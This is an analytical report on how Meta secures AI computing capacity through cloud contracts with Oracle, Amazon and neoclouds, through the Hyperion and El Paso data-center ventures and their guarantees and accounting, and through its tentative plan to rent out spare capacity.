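The $20 billion figure for Oracle comes from talks, not a signed contract. On September 19, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Oracle in Talks With Meta on $20 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2025) reported that Oracle might supply computing power over several years for training and running Meta's AI models. Its unnamed sources said the total could rise and other terms could change. *Oracle eyes $20 billion AI cloud computing deal with Meta, source says* (Wang, 2025) reported that the capacity would add to what Meta already got from other cloud providers.

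Oracle confirmed four weeks later that Meta was a customer. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had signed $65 billion of new cloud contracts within 30 days. Newsio's *Oracle stock rises as company confirms Meta cloud deal* (2025) reported that the total covered seven contracts with four customers, including Meta. In December, Oracle (2025) named Meta and Nvidia when explaining why its backlog had grown by $68 billion in a quarter. Its finance chief referred to "contracts signed with Meta, NVIDIA, and others" on the call with investors, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q2 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*.

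Meta has therefore signed at least one contract with Oracle, but neither the price nor the exact length is public. The four customers averaged about $16 billion each, so $20 billion is plausible for Meta. Over five years, a $20 billion contract would cost Meta about $4 billion a year, more than it will pay Nebius for dedicated capacity. Oracle has not said how much of Meta's capacity is already running.

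Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has announced a policy of "chip neutrality", under which Oracle will install whichever chips its customers want. AMD (2025) announced that Oracle would begin with 50,000 AMD MI450 chips in the third quarter of 2026 and add more from 2027. Meta could get more AMD capacity through Oracle without having to find buildings for it, but neither company has said which chips their contract covers.

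Oracle also has a much larger business than CoreWeave to support its AI construction. Its operating income was $4.7 billion in the quarter ending in November 2025, more than 20 times what CoreWeave earned in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's operations produced $22.3 billion of cash over twelve months.

Oracle's finances are still weaker than Google's or Amazon's. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion, which would be more than half of Oracle's $523 billion backlog if the backlog includes all of it. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on buildings it had leased to serve OpenAI, and Meta's contract is too small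 to protect Oracle from that.

Oracle rents some of its data centers from the same companies that Meta does. Crusoe built the first Abilene campus for Oracle, which supplies computing there to OpenAI. At Childress, Meta deals with Crusoe directly and would probably run the machines itself, as Oracle does for OpenAI. *Oracle Confirms Deal with Meat, Sees AI Cloud Margin Up to 40%* (Sun, 2025) reports that Oracle expects margins of up to 40% on its AI cloud business. Meta therefore has a financial reason to run the machines itself, because it could keep the part of its payments that becomes Oracle's profit.

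Meta presumably accepted that cost to get the capacity sooner. Wang described the talks as part of Meta's effort to get computing power faster, and Magouyrk said customers were signing contracts as quickly as Oracle could find supply.

### Amazon: ordinary processors for AI agents

Amazon's agreement is the best documented of the four suppliers' deals, because both sides announced it. On April 24, 2026, Meta (2026) said it would use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, a central processing unit (CPU) that Amazon designs. A CPU is the general-purpose chip that runs most software, and its cores are the units that carry out instructions. Amazon's *The deal helps power the agentic workloads behind Meta’s AI efforts* confirmed that Meta had signed and could expand the deployment later.

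Neither announcement gives a price or an end date. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026) describes a multiyear deal, worth billions of dollars, for Meta to rent hundreds of thousands of chips. Each Graviton5, the newest version, has 192 cores, according to Network World's *Meta’s compute grab continues* (2026). At least 200,000 of them would provide more than 38 million cores, which fits the companies' description.

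According to Meta's accounts, the contracts it signed in April added about $24 billion to its firm commitments. If the Amazon agreement was one of them, Meta's minimum payment to Amazon is at most that amount, and probably much less.

Meta wants CPUs for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. For example, if a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, a model running on GPUs proposes a change to the code. CPUs then run the program, test the change and search other files, and the model uses the results to decide what to do next. An agent may repeat this many times for one request, so a company that serves more agents needs more CPUs as well as more GPUs.

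Neoclouds specialize in GPUs, and only Amazon offers Graviton processors. By renting Graviton processors in large numbers, Meta can keep more of its own buildings and power for AI chips. SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026) says Meta will "purchase access" to the cores, which suggests that the machines will stay in Amazon's data centers.

Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, called "diversifying our compute sources" a "strategic imperative" when Meta announced the deal. Graviton gives Meta another supplier and another type of chip, but Graviton chips are CPUs, which are far too slow at the arithmetic behind large AI models to replace GPUs that CoreWeave or Nebius failed to deliver. Google's TPUs and Oracle's GPUs are closer substitutes, though Meta could use them at short notice only if Google or Oracle had some to spare.

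### Contracts that may not be public

Meta may have other cloud suppliers that nobody has named. Its firm non-lease commitments grew by about $217 billion between March and September 2026. Of the cloud contracts with known suppliers, only Amazon's dates from those months. Orders for servers and construction could explain most of the increase, but Meta does not publish a breakdown. Oracle named Meta as a customer only after signing, and Google has never confirmed its contracts with Meta, so the total could include a large cloud deal that neither side has announced.

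## Hyperion: a data center Meta builds and then leases

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be Meta's largest data center. Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished campus, but funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture that owns it. As with a neocloud contract, other investors pay most of the building costs and Meta pays them back over time. But Meta has to supply its own chips, and it has promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves early and the campus has fallen in value.

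### The site and its power supply

Meta's original plan for Hyperion, announced in December 2024, was a $10 billion data center of 4 million square feet on 2,250 acres (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*). On July 13, 2026, Meta raised the planned capacity from 2 GW to 5 GW (Tom's Hardware, *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*). The campus will now cover nearly 10 million square feet and cost more than $50 billion (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*).

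The 5 GW covers only computing equipment, so the campus will need more once cooling is included. *Meta says it will spend an extra $40bn* (Collins, 2026) reports that the campus will require ten gas-fired power plants and use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The regional utility, Entergy, is due to supply up to 3 GW by December 2028, according to an S&P analysis reposted by invest24. That would probably be enough for the original 2 GW and its cooling, but not for the expanded campus. Meta and Entergy also back new batteries and grid upgrades, according to ConstructConnect's *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center to 5GW* (2026). Meta has promised to match its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, which generally means buying an equal amount of clean power, not necessarily from plants near the site.

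Meta expected to start building in December 2024 and finish in 2030, according to ITPro's *Meta just unveiled plans to spend $10 billion*. Red River Radio's *Even During Construction of Meta’s $50 Billion “Hyperion” for Emergence of Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the campus was still under construction at the end of July 2026. Meta's leases there do not begin until 2029, so Hyperion probably will not relieve a shortage of computing in 2026 or 2027.

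### Where the $27 billion comes from

Meta (2025) announced the venture with Blue Owl's funds on October 21, 2025. It put the development cost at about $27 billion, for buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Servers are not on that list. The money moves in five steps:

1. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings to the venture.
2. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. This left Blue Owl's funds with 80% and Meta with 20%. If $7 billion bought 80%, Meta's land and buildings must have been worth about $4.8 billion.
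3. Beignet Investor, the holding company for Blue Owl's share, borrowed by selling $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. The buyers included the bond investor PIMCO.
4. The owners pay for construction in proportion to their shares, which comes to about $21.6 billion from Blue Owl's side and $5.4 billion from Meta. Meta manages the work for the venture.
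5. Once the buildings are ready, Meta leases them and pays rent. Beignet's share of the rent goes toward repaying the bondholders.

Beignet borrowed more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost. It probably uses most of the extra to pay interest until the rent begins. At an assumed rate of 6.5%, interest on the bonds would be about $1.8 billion a year and would total nearly $6 billion by the start of 2029.

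Reports disagree about how expensive this borrowing was. 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026) describes the cost as only slightly above that of Meta's own debt. invest24 puts the interest rate at 2.25 percentage points above that of US government bonds and considers it rather high, given S&P's A+ rating for the Hyperion bonds, only one step below Meta's AA-. Meta presumably pays the extra interest through its rent, in return for not having to borrow the money itself.

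The venture also reduces Meta's reported capital expenditure, which excludes Blue Owl's share of the construction and apparently Meta's own share too. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) valued its stake at $2.37 billion, up $540 million in three months. It reported spending $544 million on stakes in private companies that quarter, which suggests that it records its construction payments as investments of this kind. If Meta had kept the whole project, it would have had about $22 billion left to spend on it after October 2025. Spread over the years to 2029, that is $5 billion to $7 billion a year, at most 5% of the capital expenditure Meta expects in 2026. Meta still has to buy the servers, which will probably affect its spending much more.

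### A four-year lease that can last twenty

Meta signed leases with an initial term of four years and can renew them for up to 20 years in total. It puts the rent for the initial terms at about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year if all the leases run at the same time. Meta's dedicated orders from Nebius cost almost the same in total, but they buy computing capacity rather than the use of a data center.

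| | Hyperion leases | Nebius dedicated orders |
|---|---|---|
| Committed value | $12.31 billion over four years | $12 billion over five years |
| What Meta gets | Buildings with power and cooling | Running servers |
| Who owns the chips | Meta | Nebius |
| Start | 2029 | In stages from early 2027 |
| When the first term ends | Meta can renew, or leave and perhaps owe a further payment | Nebius keeps the aging chips |

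Four years of rent would leave most of Beignet's debt unpaid. If Beignet receives about $2.5 billion a year, or 80% of the rent, and pays 6.5% interest, it would still owe about $24 billion when Meta could first leave. At that rate, repaying everything would take about 20 years, the longest Meta can stay.

Bond investors were unlikely to lend $27.3 billion against a four-year lease alone. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the data center is worth less than an agreed sum when Meta leaves. The guarantee made "all the difference" in starting a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

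The agreed sum, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or chooses not to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, the most it can owe is the threshold for that property minus the property's market value at the time. Meta does not list the other conditions or say how quickly the threshold falls.

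### If Meta left after four years

Suppose Meta moves out of the whole campus at the end of the initial term, when the threshold has fallen to $24 billion. (This figure is invented but close to what Beignet would still owe in the example above.) The amount Meta has to pay then depends on what the campus is worth. The figures are in billions of dollars and ignore any change in the value of Meta's 20% stake.

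| Value of the campus | Rent already paid | Payment under the guarantee | Total | Average per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12.3 | 0 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 9 | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 19 | 31.3 | 7.8 |

If the campus is worth $26 billion, the short lease gives Meta flexibility because it can leave at no extra cost. If the campus is worth $15 billion, leaving would cost Meta $9 billion, while renewing for four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion but let it keep using the campus. If the campus is worth $5 billion, renewing would cost less than leaving, even if Meta had no use for the buildings. But renewing might only postpone the payment, since the guarantee would still apply when the second term ended.

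The campus is also more likely to have a low value when Meta wants to leave. Meta's most obvious reason for giving up a data center this large would be weak demand for AI computing, in which case other companies would offer little for it. Meta took a similar risk with its five-year backstop for Nebius, but the Hyperion guarantee lasts 16 years and initially puts nearly twice as much money at risk. But Meta would owe little if it left because it had built something better elsewhere while the market was still strong.

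### The dispute over Meta's balance sheet

Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds do not appear among Meta's debts because Meta did not issue them. Meta's balance sheet for March 2026 includes only the $2.37 billion stake. In the notes, Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion. This includes the stake, the rent for the initial terms, the full guarantee and about $3.3 billion of construction money that Meta still has to contribute. Meta is unlikely to lose the full $45.99 billion, partly because the rent buys it the use of the campus and the guarantee shrinks over time.

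Critics argue that the venture's assets and liabilities belong on Meta's balance sheet. Accountants call such a venture a variable interest entity, which broadly means that voting shares alone don't determine who controls it. Under US rules, a company must include the entity in its own accounts if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and stands to take a significant part of its losses or gains. The $28 billion guarantee exposes Meta to significant losses, so the dispute is mainly about whether Meta has the power to direct those activities.

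Meta argues that the venture's performance depends most on "remarketing" the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings. Meta does not have the power to direct those decisions, so it concludes that it does not control the venture.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal pointed to "aggressive accounting" in the arrangement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026). The Journal noted that the treatment assumes Meta lacks control even though Meta is an expert in running data centers. Meta also manages the construction and the property, and it alone decides whether to renew the leases. The venture needs to look for another tenant only if Meta leaves.

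Meta's position is more reasonable than it may sound. While Meta stays, the leases largely determine what the owners earn, so their biggest uncertainty is what the campus would be worth without Meta. That depends on how well someone else can rent or sell it. But the campus needs remarketing only if Meta leaves, which is Meta's decision, so it is hard to call remarketing clearly the most important activity.

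Two further judgments keep Meta's recorded obligations low. Meta counts only the initial terms as committed rent, which implies that it is not reasonably certain to renew. It also records no liability for the guarantee, because it does not consider a payment probable. These judgments are in tension, since Meta is more likely to owe money under the guarantee if it does not renew. They are still compatible if Meta will probably renew but is not reasonably certain to, or if the campus will probably keep its value. If Meta changed either judgment, it might have to record a larger liability.

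Ernst & Young (EY), Meta's auditor, accepted the accounting but listed it in Meta's annual report for 2025 as a "critical audit matter", meaning that it was difficult to audit. Slashdot describes this as a rare label for a single prominent transaction. Hills reports in *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* that EY found the work "especially challenging" because it required judgment about which activities matter most, and Meta's argument depends on that same point. In *Beyond the hype*, an analysis of EY's note, deepquarry takes no position on whether Meta should include the venture in its accounts.

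Meta publishes the size of its guarantee and its maximum exposure, so critics' comparison of the arrangement to Enron is weak. Enron, an energy company, used separate entities to hide debt before it collapsed in 2001. Such commitments are also common among large technology companies. A study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI debt, all of it legal, at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, as reported in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026).

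The bond rating is better evidence of who bears the risk. A new holding company whose main asset was a share in one unfinished campus could hardly have earned an A+ rating without Meta's promises. An investor estimating what Meta owes could reasonably add the $27.3 billion to its long-term debt, increasing the total by a third. That would be too cautious if the campus kept its value, but leaving the bonds out would be further from how the lenders seem to see the deal. The accounting may still be correct, because the rules require Meta to consolidate the venture only if it has power over the venture as well as exposure to its losses.

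### El Paso and other guarantees

Meta used almost the same structure for a campus in El Paso, Texas. It announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for that campus on July 28, 2026, and expected to complete the deal within days (Meta, 2026).

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Funds managed by Blue Owl | Funds managed by BlackRock |
| Planned capacity | 2 GW before the 2026 expansion | 1 GW |
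| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt on the partner's side | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Threshold as a share of cost | 104% | 93% |
| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |

El Paso costs nearly the same per gigawatt as Hyperion, but Meta guarantees a slightly smaller share of the cost. Meta says it chose BlackRock after a "highly competitive process", which may have helped Meta get better terms. Together the two deals put almost $40 billion of debt on the partners' side, nearly half as much as Meta's own long-term debt.

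The El Paso figures also show why Hyperion's $50 billion price is hard to interpret. Meta describes its investment in El Paso as "over $10 billion", although the venture's development cost is $14 billion. Meta evidently calculates the investment figures it announces to local communities differently from a venture's budget. The $23 billion difference between Hyperion's $50 billion and $27 billion figures therefore doesn't show how much still needs financing.

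Other companies have used the same kind of guarantee since Meta first used it at Hyperion. 金融界 reports that US technology companies guaranteed as much as $300 billion for AI data centers and chips in one year. Chip maker Broadcom provided about $29 billion of support for a company that buys Google-designed chips and rents them to the AI developer Anthropic. A guarantee on chips is riskier than one on a building of the same price, because chips become outdated much sooner.

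### How long Meta's own sites take

Meta has brought new AI capacity into service much faster in Ohio than it plans to in Louisiana. Its Prometheus cluster is in New Albany, where Meta already had a data center. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the site two years earlier as a conventional data center handling web traffic. By October 2026 Meta had finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models.

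| Site | Start of construction | First service | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024, as planned | 2029, when the leases begin | At least four years |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Conversion began around late 2024 or later | First phase in use by October 2026 | About two years or less |
| El Paso, Texas | Probably by March 2026 | 2028, as planned | At least 21 months |

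The El Paso start date is inferred from Meta's decision in March 2026 to transfer $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a partner for joint development. Those assets were probably the El Paso site, which Meta valued at about $2.3 billion in July. If Meta began work there well before March, the building time is longer than the table suggests.

Prometheus was quicker partly because Meta did not start with an empty site. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in conventional buildings, newer ones designed for AI, and what Lee and colleagues call "rapid deployment structures". Fiber-optic cables connect the GPUs so that they work as a single machine, and Meta is still expanding the cluster toward about a million GPUs. Meta can repeat this approach only where it already has suitable land, buildings and power, and Hyperion started without buildings.

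Nebius planned to begin deliveries within about a year of signing its March 2026 agreement with Meta, but some of the buildings may already have been under construction when it signed. Crusoe's schedule for its Childress campus is easier to compare with Meta's own sites because it is measured from the start of construction, with the first building due to be completed 19 months later.

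## Meta's plan to sell computing capacity

On July 1, 2026, less than two weeks after Stan reported on Meta's deals with Crusoe, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its spare AI capacity. Meta has since confirmed that it is considering this. But by early December, it did not appear to have launched a rental service, signed a contract or named a customer.

### What Meta was preparing

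Bloomberg's unnamed sources described two possible products, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta could sell access to AI models running on its own machines, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, or rent out raw computing capacity, as CoreWeave does. The plans were at an early stage and could still change. A new unit called Meta Compute would be in charge, led by Janardhan, Meta president Dina Powell McCormick, and Daniel Gross of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's AI models. The unit is also involved in construction, since Zuckerberg later described the El Paso venture as part of the Meta Compute effort.

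By the end of July, Meta was selling a version of the first product. Developers could pay to use its Muse Spark 1.1 model through a public API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Meta had not yet sold raw capacity.

Meta's shares closed 8.8% higher on the day of the report, while CoreWeave's fell 13.9% and Nebius's fell 17%, according to *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026). Investors had worried for months about Meta's spending, and selling capacity could recover some of it. *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026) gives two reasons for the neoclouds' fall: Meta might buy less from them and might also compete with them. Nebius may have fallen further because it depends more on Meta, which accounts for about three-fifths of its announced long-term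 contracts if the backstop is counted in full.

Zuckerberg said on July 9 that selling computing power "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). On Meta's July 29 earnings call, he told investors that Meta was getting many offers for its capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". Li made a stronger claim on a follow-up call the same day, saying the offers were at "multiples" of what Meta had paid (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call*, 2026). Neither gave a price or said who had made the offers.

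The premium may also be less profitable than it sounds, because memory and other components have become more expensive since Meta bought many of its servers. If Meta had to replace the capacity it sold, it would pay today's higher prices.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of the interested companies and suggested a lease in June, before Bloomberg's report. The New York Times reported the talks on July 17, citing three sources who said the deal could be worth $10 billion over two years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026), which summarizes the Times report, the talks were at an early stage and could fail. Anthropic also wanted an option to cancel the contract early.

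At $5 billion a year, the lease would bring in almost as much as the average of about $5.9 billion a year that Meta's two large CoreWeave orders cost from 2027. But it would not take much capacity. Nebius earned more than $25 million a year per megawatt on the contracts it signed in the third quarter. At that price, $5 billion would pay for at most 200 megawatts, one-eighth of the capacity Meta has reportedly contracted from Crusoe.

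Anthropic already rents SpaceX's Colossus supercomputers for $1.25 billion a month, three times the monthly cost of the proposed Meta lease. The SpaceX contract lasts 180 days, and either company can end it earlier with 90 days' notice. A similar clause in the Meta lease would let Meta take the machines back if its own teams needed them. But the reported request was for Anthropic's right to leave, and it is unclear whether Meta would have the same right.

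Anthropic and Meta compete in language models, so Meta would be supplying a rival, as Google does when it rents chips to Meta. Anthropic's proposal suggests that it was short of capacity, but is weaker evidence that Meta had any to spare, since Meta didn't initiate it.

Neither company appears to have announced an agreement since. In July, Zuckerberg promised to share more "soon", but Li said Meta had no definite timeline for selling capacity. The milestones Zuckerberg cited with Meta's third-quarter results in October included a personal AI agent called Muse and Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model.

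Meta could have signed a contract privately, as it seems to have done with Google, but a lease of this size would be hard to hide for long. It would bring in $1.25 billion a quarter. Meta's apps earned only about $1 billion from sources other than advertising in the second quarter, so that figure would more than double if Meta recorded the lease there.

### Buying and selling at the same time

On the July call, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while considering offers for its own. He suggested the reason might be timing, or the different chips that training and inference need. Zuckerberg replied, without choosing either explanation, that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", so Meta had both outside offers for its capacity and valuable uses of its own.

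Timing is a good explanation for why Meta buys capacity from cloud providers. Li said most of the capacity Meta is building or leasing will come online in later years, while cloud providers have some ready now. Meta's El Paso campus and Crusoe's first Childress building are due in 2028, and the Hyperion leases begin in 2029. Meta could therefore be short of capacity in 2026 and 2027, then have too much when several large sites open close together.

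Timing explains the proposed lease to Anthropic less well. A two-year lease starting in late 2026 would cover all of 2027, a year for which Meta is buying capacity from neoclouds. The reports give no start date, and a later one would fit this explanation better. Meta may also have spare capacity for shorter periods, for example when a training run ends before the next model is ready. It could lease out that capacity for a few months at a time, but a two-year lease would need a clause that let Meta take the machines back.

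Another possibility is that Meta has the wrong kind of capacity. Li said Meta's workloads differ greatly in their computing, memory and networking requirements, and that the company tries to use the best chip for each. Meta might have older Nvidia chips that are no longer suitable for training its largest models but are still useful to others. Intrator's remarks about strong prices for older chips suggest Meta could find customers for them. It could then rent Vera Rubin systems from CoreWeave and Nebius while leasing out its older machines.

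Meta also designs its own chips, called MTIA, and Deutscher writes that Meta's cloud service might offer them. They would probably be harder to sell to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic's software already runs on Nvidia chips and that adapting it to Meta's would take a lot of work. The reports do not say which chips Anthropic wanted. If it wanted the newest Nvidia systems, a mismatch would not explain the deal, because Meta is paying neoclouds for the same systems.

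Meta may also have ordered too much. Zuckerberg acknowledged this risk in October 2025, saying that in the worst case Meta would have "pre-built for a couple of years", according to Briefly's *5 of the biggest takeaways from Meta's Q3 earnings call*. Meta would then bear the extra depreciation until it needed the capacity. Bloomberg described the capacity as "excess", which also suggests that Meta ordered too much.

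Most of the evidence from 2026 is against this explanation, at least for the next year or so. Li said Meta was short of computing capacity even for its existing business, where it had profitable uses for more. (Li said "demand constrained" on the main call, but Meta corrected this to "supply constrained" in the transcript. The correction is believable because the rest of Li's answer makes sense only with "supply".) Meta's firm commitments then grew by about $182 billion in the third quarter, whereas a company with too much capacity would normally have slowed its orders.

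Li was much less certain about 2028 and later. For those years, Meta is securing land, power and buildings but waiting to decide on chips until it knows more. If it has overestimated its needs, it is therefore more likely to have surplus data centers than surplus servers. Meta could lease empty buildings to another company, but that would not be a cloud business.

Unlike those three explanations, Zuckerberg's answer doesn't depend on Meta having capacity it can't use well. If an outside customer will pay more for capacity than an internal project is worth, Meta can gain by selling it, even when its own teams want more capacity. But this alone doesn't explain why Meta keeps buying, since it would have to replace what it sells at the same high market price.

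Buying and selling capacity at the same time can still make sense if long contracts are cheaper than short ones. Meta has strong credit and can commit for five years, so it should be able to get a better price than a customer that wants only two. Suppose Meta pays $18 million (an invented figure) a year per megawatt for 100 megawatts over five years, and leases similar capacity to a customer for two years at $25 million. Meta would gain $700 million a year, or $1.4 billion over the two years. If the customer then left and the market price had fallen to $12 million, renting out the capacity for the remaining three years would lose Meta $1.8 billion, more than its earlier gain. Neoclouds take the same risk when they sign short contracts, but Meta is better protected because it could use the machines itself.

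The details of a signed contract would help to show which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity arrives at the wrong time | Short leases, leases that begin as large sites open, or a right for Meta to take machines back | Talks about a two-year lease with no reported start date |
| Chips or sites suit other work | Customers getting older Nvidia chips or MTIA while Meta rents newer systems | No chips or sites named |
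| Meta ordered too much | Canceled or delayed orders, write-downs, or long leases of the newest chips | Commitments still growing in September 2026 |
| Outside customers pay more | Sales at high prices while Meta's own teams remain short | Zuckerberg and Li's description of the offers |

Figures on how much of Meta's equipment is idle would be better evidence than any of these, but Meta does not appear to publish them. High prices best explain Meta's interest in selling capacity, and timing best explains its contracts with neoclouds. Both could be true without a large surplus in 2026. The argument that Meta ordered too much could become much stronger in 2028, when more of the buildings are ready.

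### Whether Meta may resell rented capacity

Neither Meta nor its suppliers appear to have announced that Meta may resell the capacity it rents. CoreWeave's master agreement requires Meta to get consent before transferring the agreement, but letting an outside customer use the machines would not necessarily be a transfer. The order forms, which are confidential, could allow or forbid resale. It is therefore unclear from public evidence whether Meta could lease a rented CoreWeave server to Anthropic.

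Running a model for paying customers is different from leasing them a server. CoreWeave says the capacity in its March 2026 order is for inference, which can include answering requests from people outside Meta. A supplier that objected to serving outside users would rule out much of what AI companies rent servers to do.

A ban on resale might make little practical difference. Meta could lease its own servers to an outside customer and move its own work to the rented ones. Its suppliers would have no obvious way to object, because Meta would be using their machines as agreed, even though it could spare its own servers only because it had rented theirs.

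This would work only if the rented machines could do the same job as Meta's own. Meta couldn't easily move a large training run from one of its own clusters to CoreWeave capacity spread over several locations, but it could move inference more easily. Where Meta owns the servers but leases the building, as it will at Hyperion, the lease might also limit what it can offer others.

Resale would help Meta least with the capacity it buys under its backstop agreement with Nebius, because Meta would be looking for customers in the same market where Nebius had just failed to find any.

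### A threat to neoclouds, or too little to sell

*Meta's alleged turn from AI buyer to seller raises new questions* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a debate over whether Meta's plan was a new way to recover its spending or a sign of a larger change in competition. In the more worrying view for neoclouds, they could lose Meta as a customer and gain it as a competitor. Dina lists CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, among the companies under threat. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* says that Meta has one of the largest collections of AI chips outside the public clouds and could sell its surplus capacity to other AI labs, which are among the neoclouds' most valuable customers.

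Meta's existing contracts limit the damage to neoclouds, since its CoreWeave orders run until 2031 and 2032 and it can't simply cancel them. The plan mainly threatens new orders, renewals and prices, and it threatens contracts with a few large customers more than the wider market. Meta could lease a block of servers to Anthropic with a fairly small team, but serving thousands of startups would require a sales force, customer support and software that it may not have. Zuckerberg called selling to large businesses a "somewhat different muscle" from those Meta has used before, and Dina notes that cloud computing is a lower-margin business that Meta has never run.

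Neoclouds did not seem to lose customers in the months after the report. CoreWeave's backlog kept growing in the third quarter, and new Nebius customers still paid large sums in advance. This is only weak evidence about the threat from Meta, which had not started competing with them, but it suggests that the market could absorb a few hundred megawatts from Meta without much effect on prices.

The opposing view is that Meta will have little to sell. Li said Meta's own training and inference come first, followed by products that sell "intelligence", such as its API and business agents. Zuckerberg expects a much higher margin on those products than on raw capacity and said it would be "foolish" to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit. Fortune (2026) described direct sales as more of a side quest than a core business. Meta's executives have a reason to play down sales, since admitting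 to a surplus would make their spending harder to defend, but they also have a reason to leave the possibility open, because investors liked it.

The growth of Muse makes a large surplus less likely. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Zuckerberg plans to make Muse's use of computing ten times more efficient within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). If use per person stayed the same, the computing that now serves 10 million people could then serve 100 million, still less than 3% of the 3.6 billion people who use at least one of Meta's apps each day. The efficiency gain would free capacity for Meta to sell only if Muse grew much more slowly than Meta hopes.

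## Why Meta rents as well as builds

Meta's arrangements for capacity it does not fully own range from signed orders with published values to deals that only unnamed sources have described. Meta rents running computers in some of these arrangements and only a building in others.

| Supplier or project | Signed or announced | Maximum value | Term | First delivery | Owner of the chips | Who bears a delay |
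|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, first large order | September 2025 | $14.2 billion | To December 2031 | Not published | CoreWeave | CoreWeave goes unpaid; Meta goes without |
| CoreWeave, second large order | March 2026 | $21 billion | To December 2032 | 2027, as reported | CoreWeave | CoreWeave goes unpaid; Meta goes without |
| Nebius, first contract | November 2025 | $3 billion | Five years | About February 2026, as planned | Nebius | Not published |
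| Nebius, dedicated orders | March 2026 | $12 billion | Five years | Early 2027 | Nebius | Nebius takes lower fees; Meta goes without |
| Nebius, backstop | March 2026 | $15 billion | Up to five years | As Nebius deploys it | Nebius | Nebius; Meta owes nothing before deployment |
| Google Cloud | August 2025, as reported | Over $10 billion, as reported | Six years | Not published | Google | Not published |
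| Google's TPUs | February 2026, as reported | Billions, as reported | Several years | Not published | Google | Not published |
| Oracle | By October 2025 | About $20 billion, as reported before signing | Several years | Not published | Oracle | Not published |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Billions, as reported | Several years | Not published | Amazon | Not published |
| Crusoe | June 2026, as reported | Not published | Not published | February 2028, as planned | Probably Meta | Not published |
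| Hyperion, with Blue Owl | October 2025 | $12.3 billion of rent, plus a guarantee of up to about $28 billion | Four years, renewable to 20 | 2029 | Meta | Probably both owners |
| El Paso, with BlackRock | July 2026 | Rent not published; guarantee of up to about $13 billion | Four years, renewable to 20 | 2028 | Meta | Probably both owners |

### How large the neocloud contracts are

Meta's contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius are worth up to $65.2 billion in total. Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Could Spend $62 Billion With CoreWeave (CRWV) and Nebius (NBIS)* gives a slightly lower total, probably because it leaves out the first Nebius contract. The $65.2 billion includes the $15 billion backstop, which Meta may never have to pay. The other $50.2 billion is firm, provided the suppliers deliver the capacity.

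The table shows these sums as yearly averages for 2027 to 2030, when all the contracts should be running, and compares them with $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's forecast for 2026 capital expenditure.

| | Total | Average per year | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $35.2 billion | $5.9 billion | 4.2% |
| Nebius, without the backstop | $15 billion | $3.0 billion | 2.1% |
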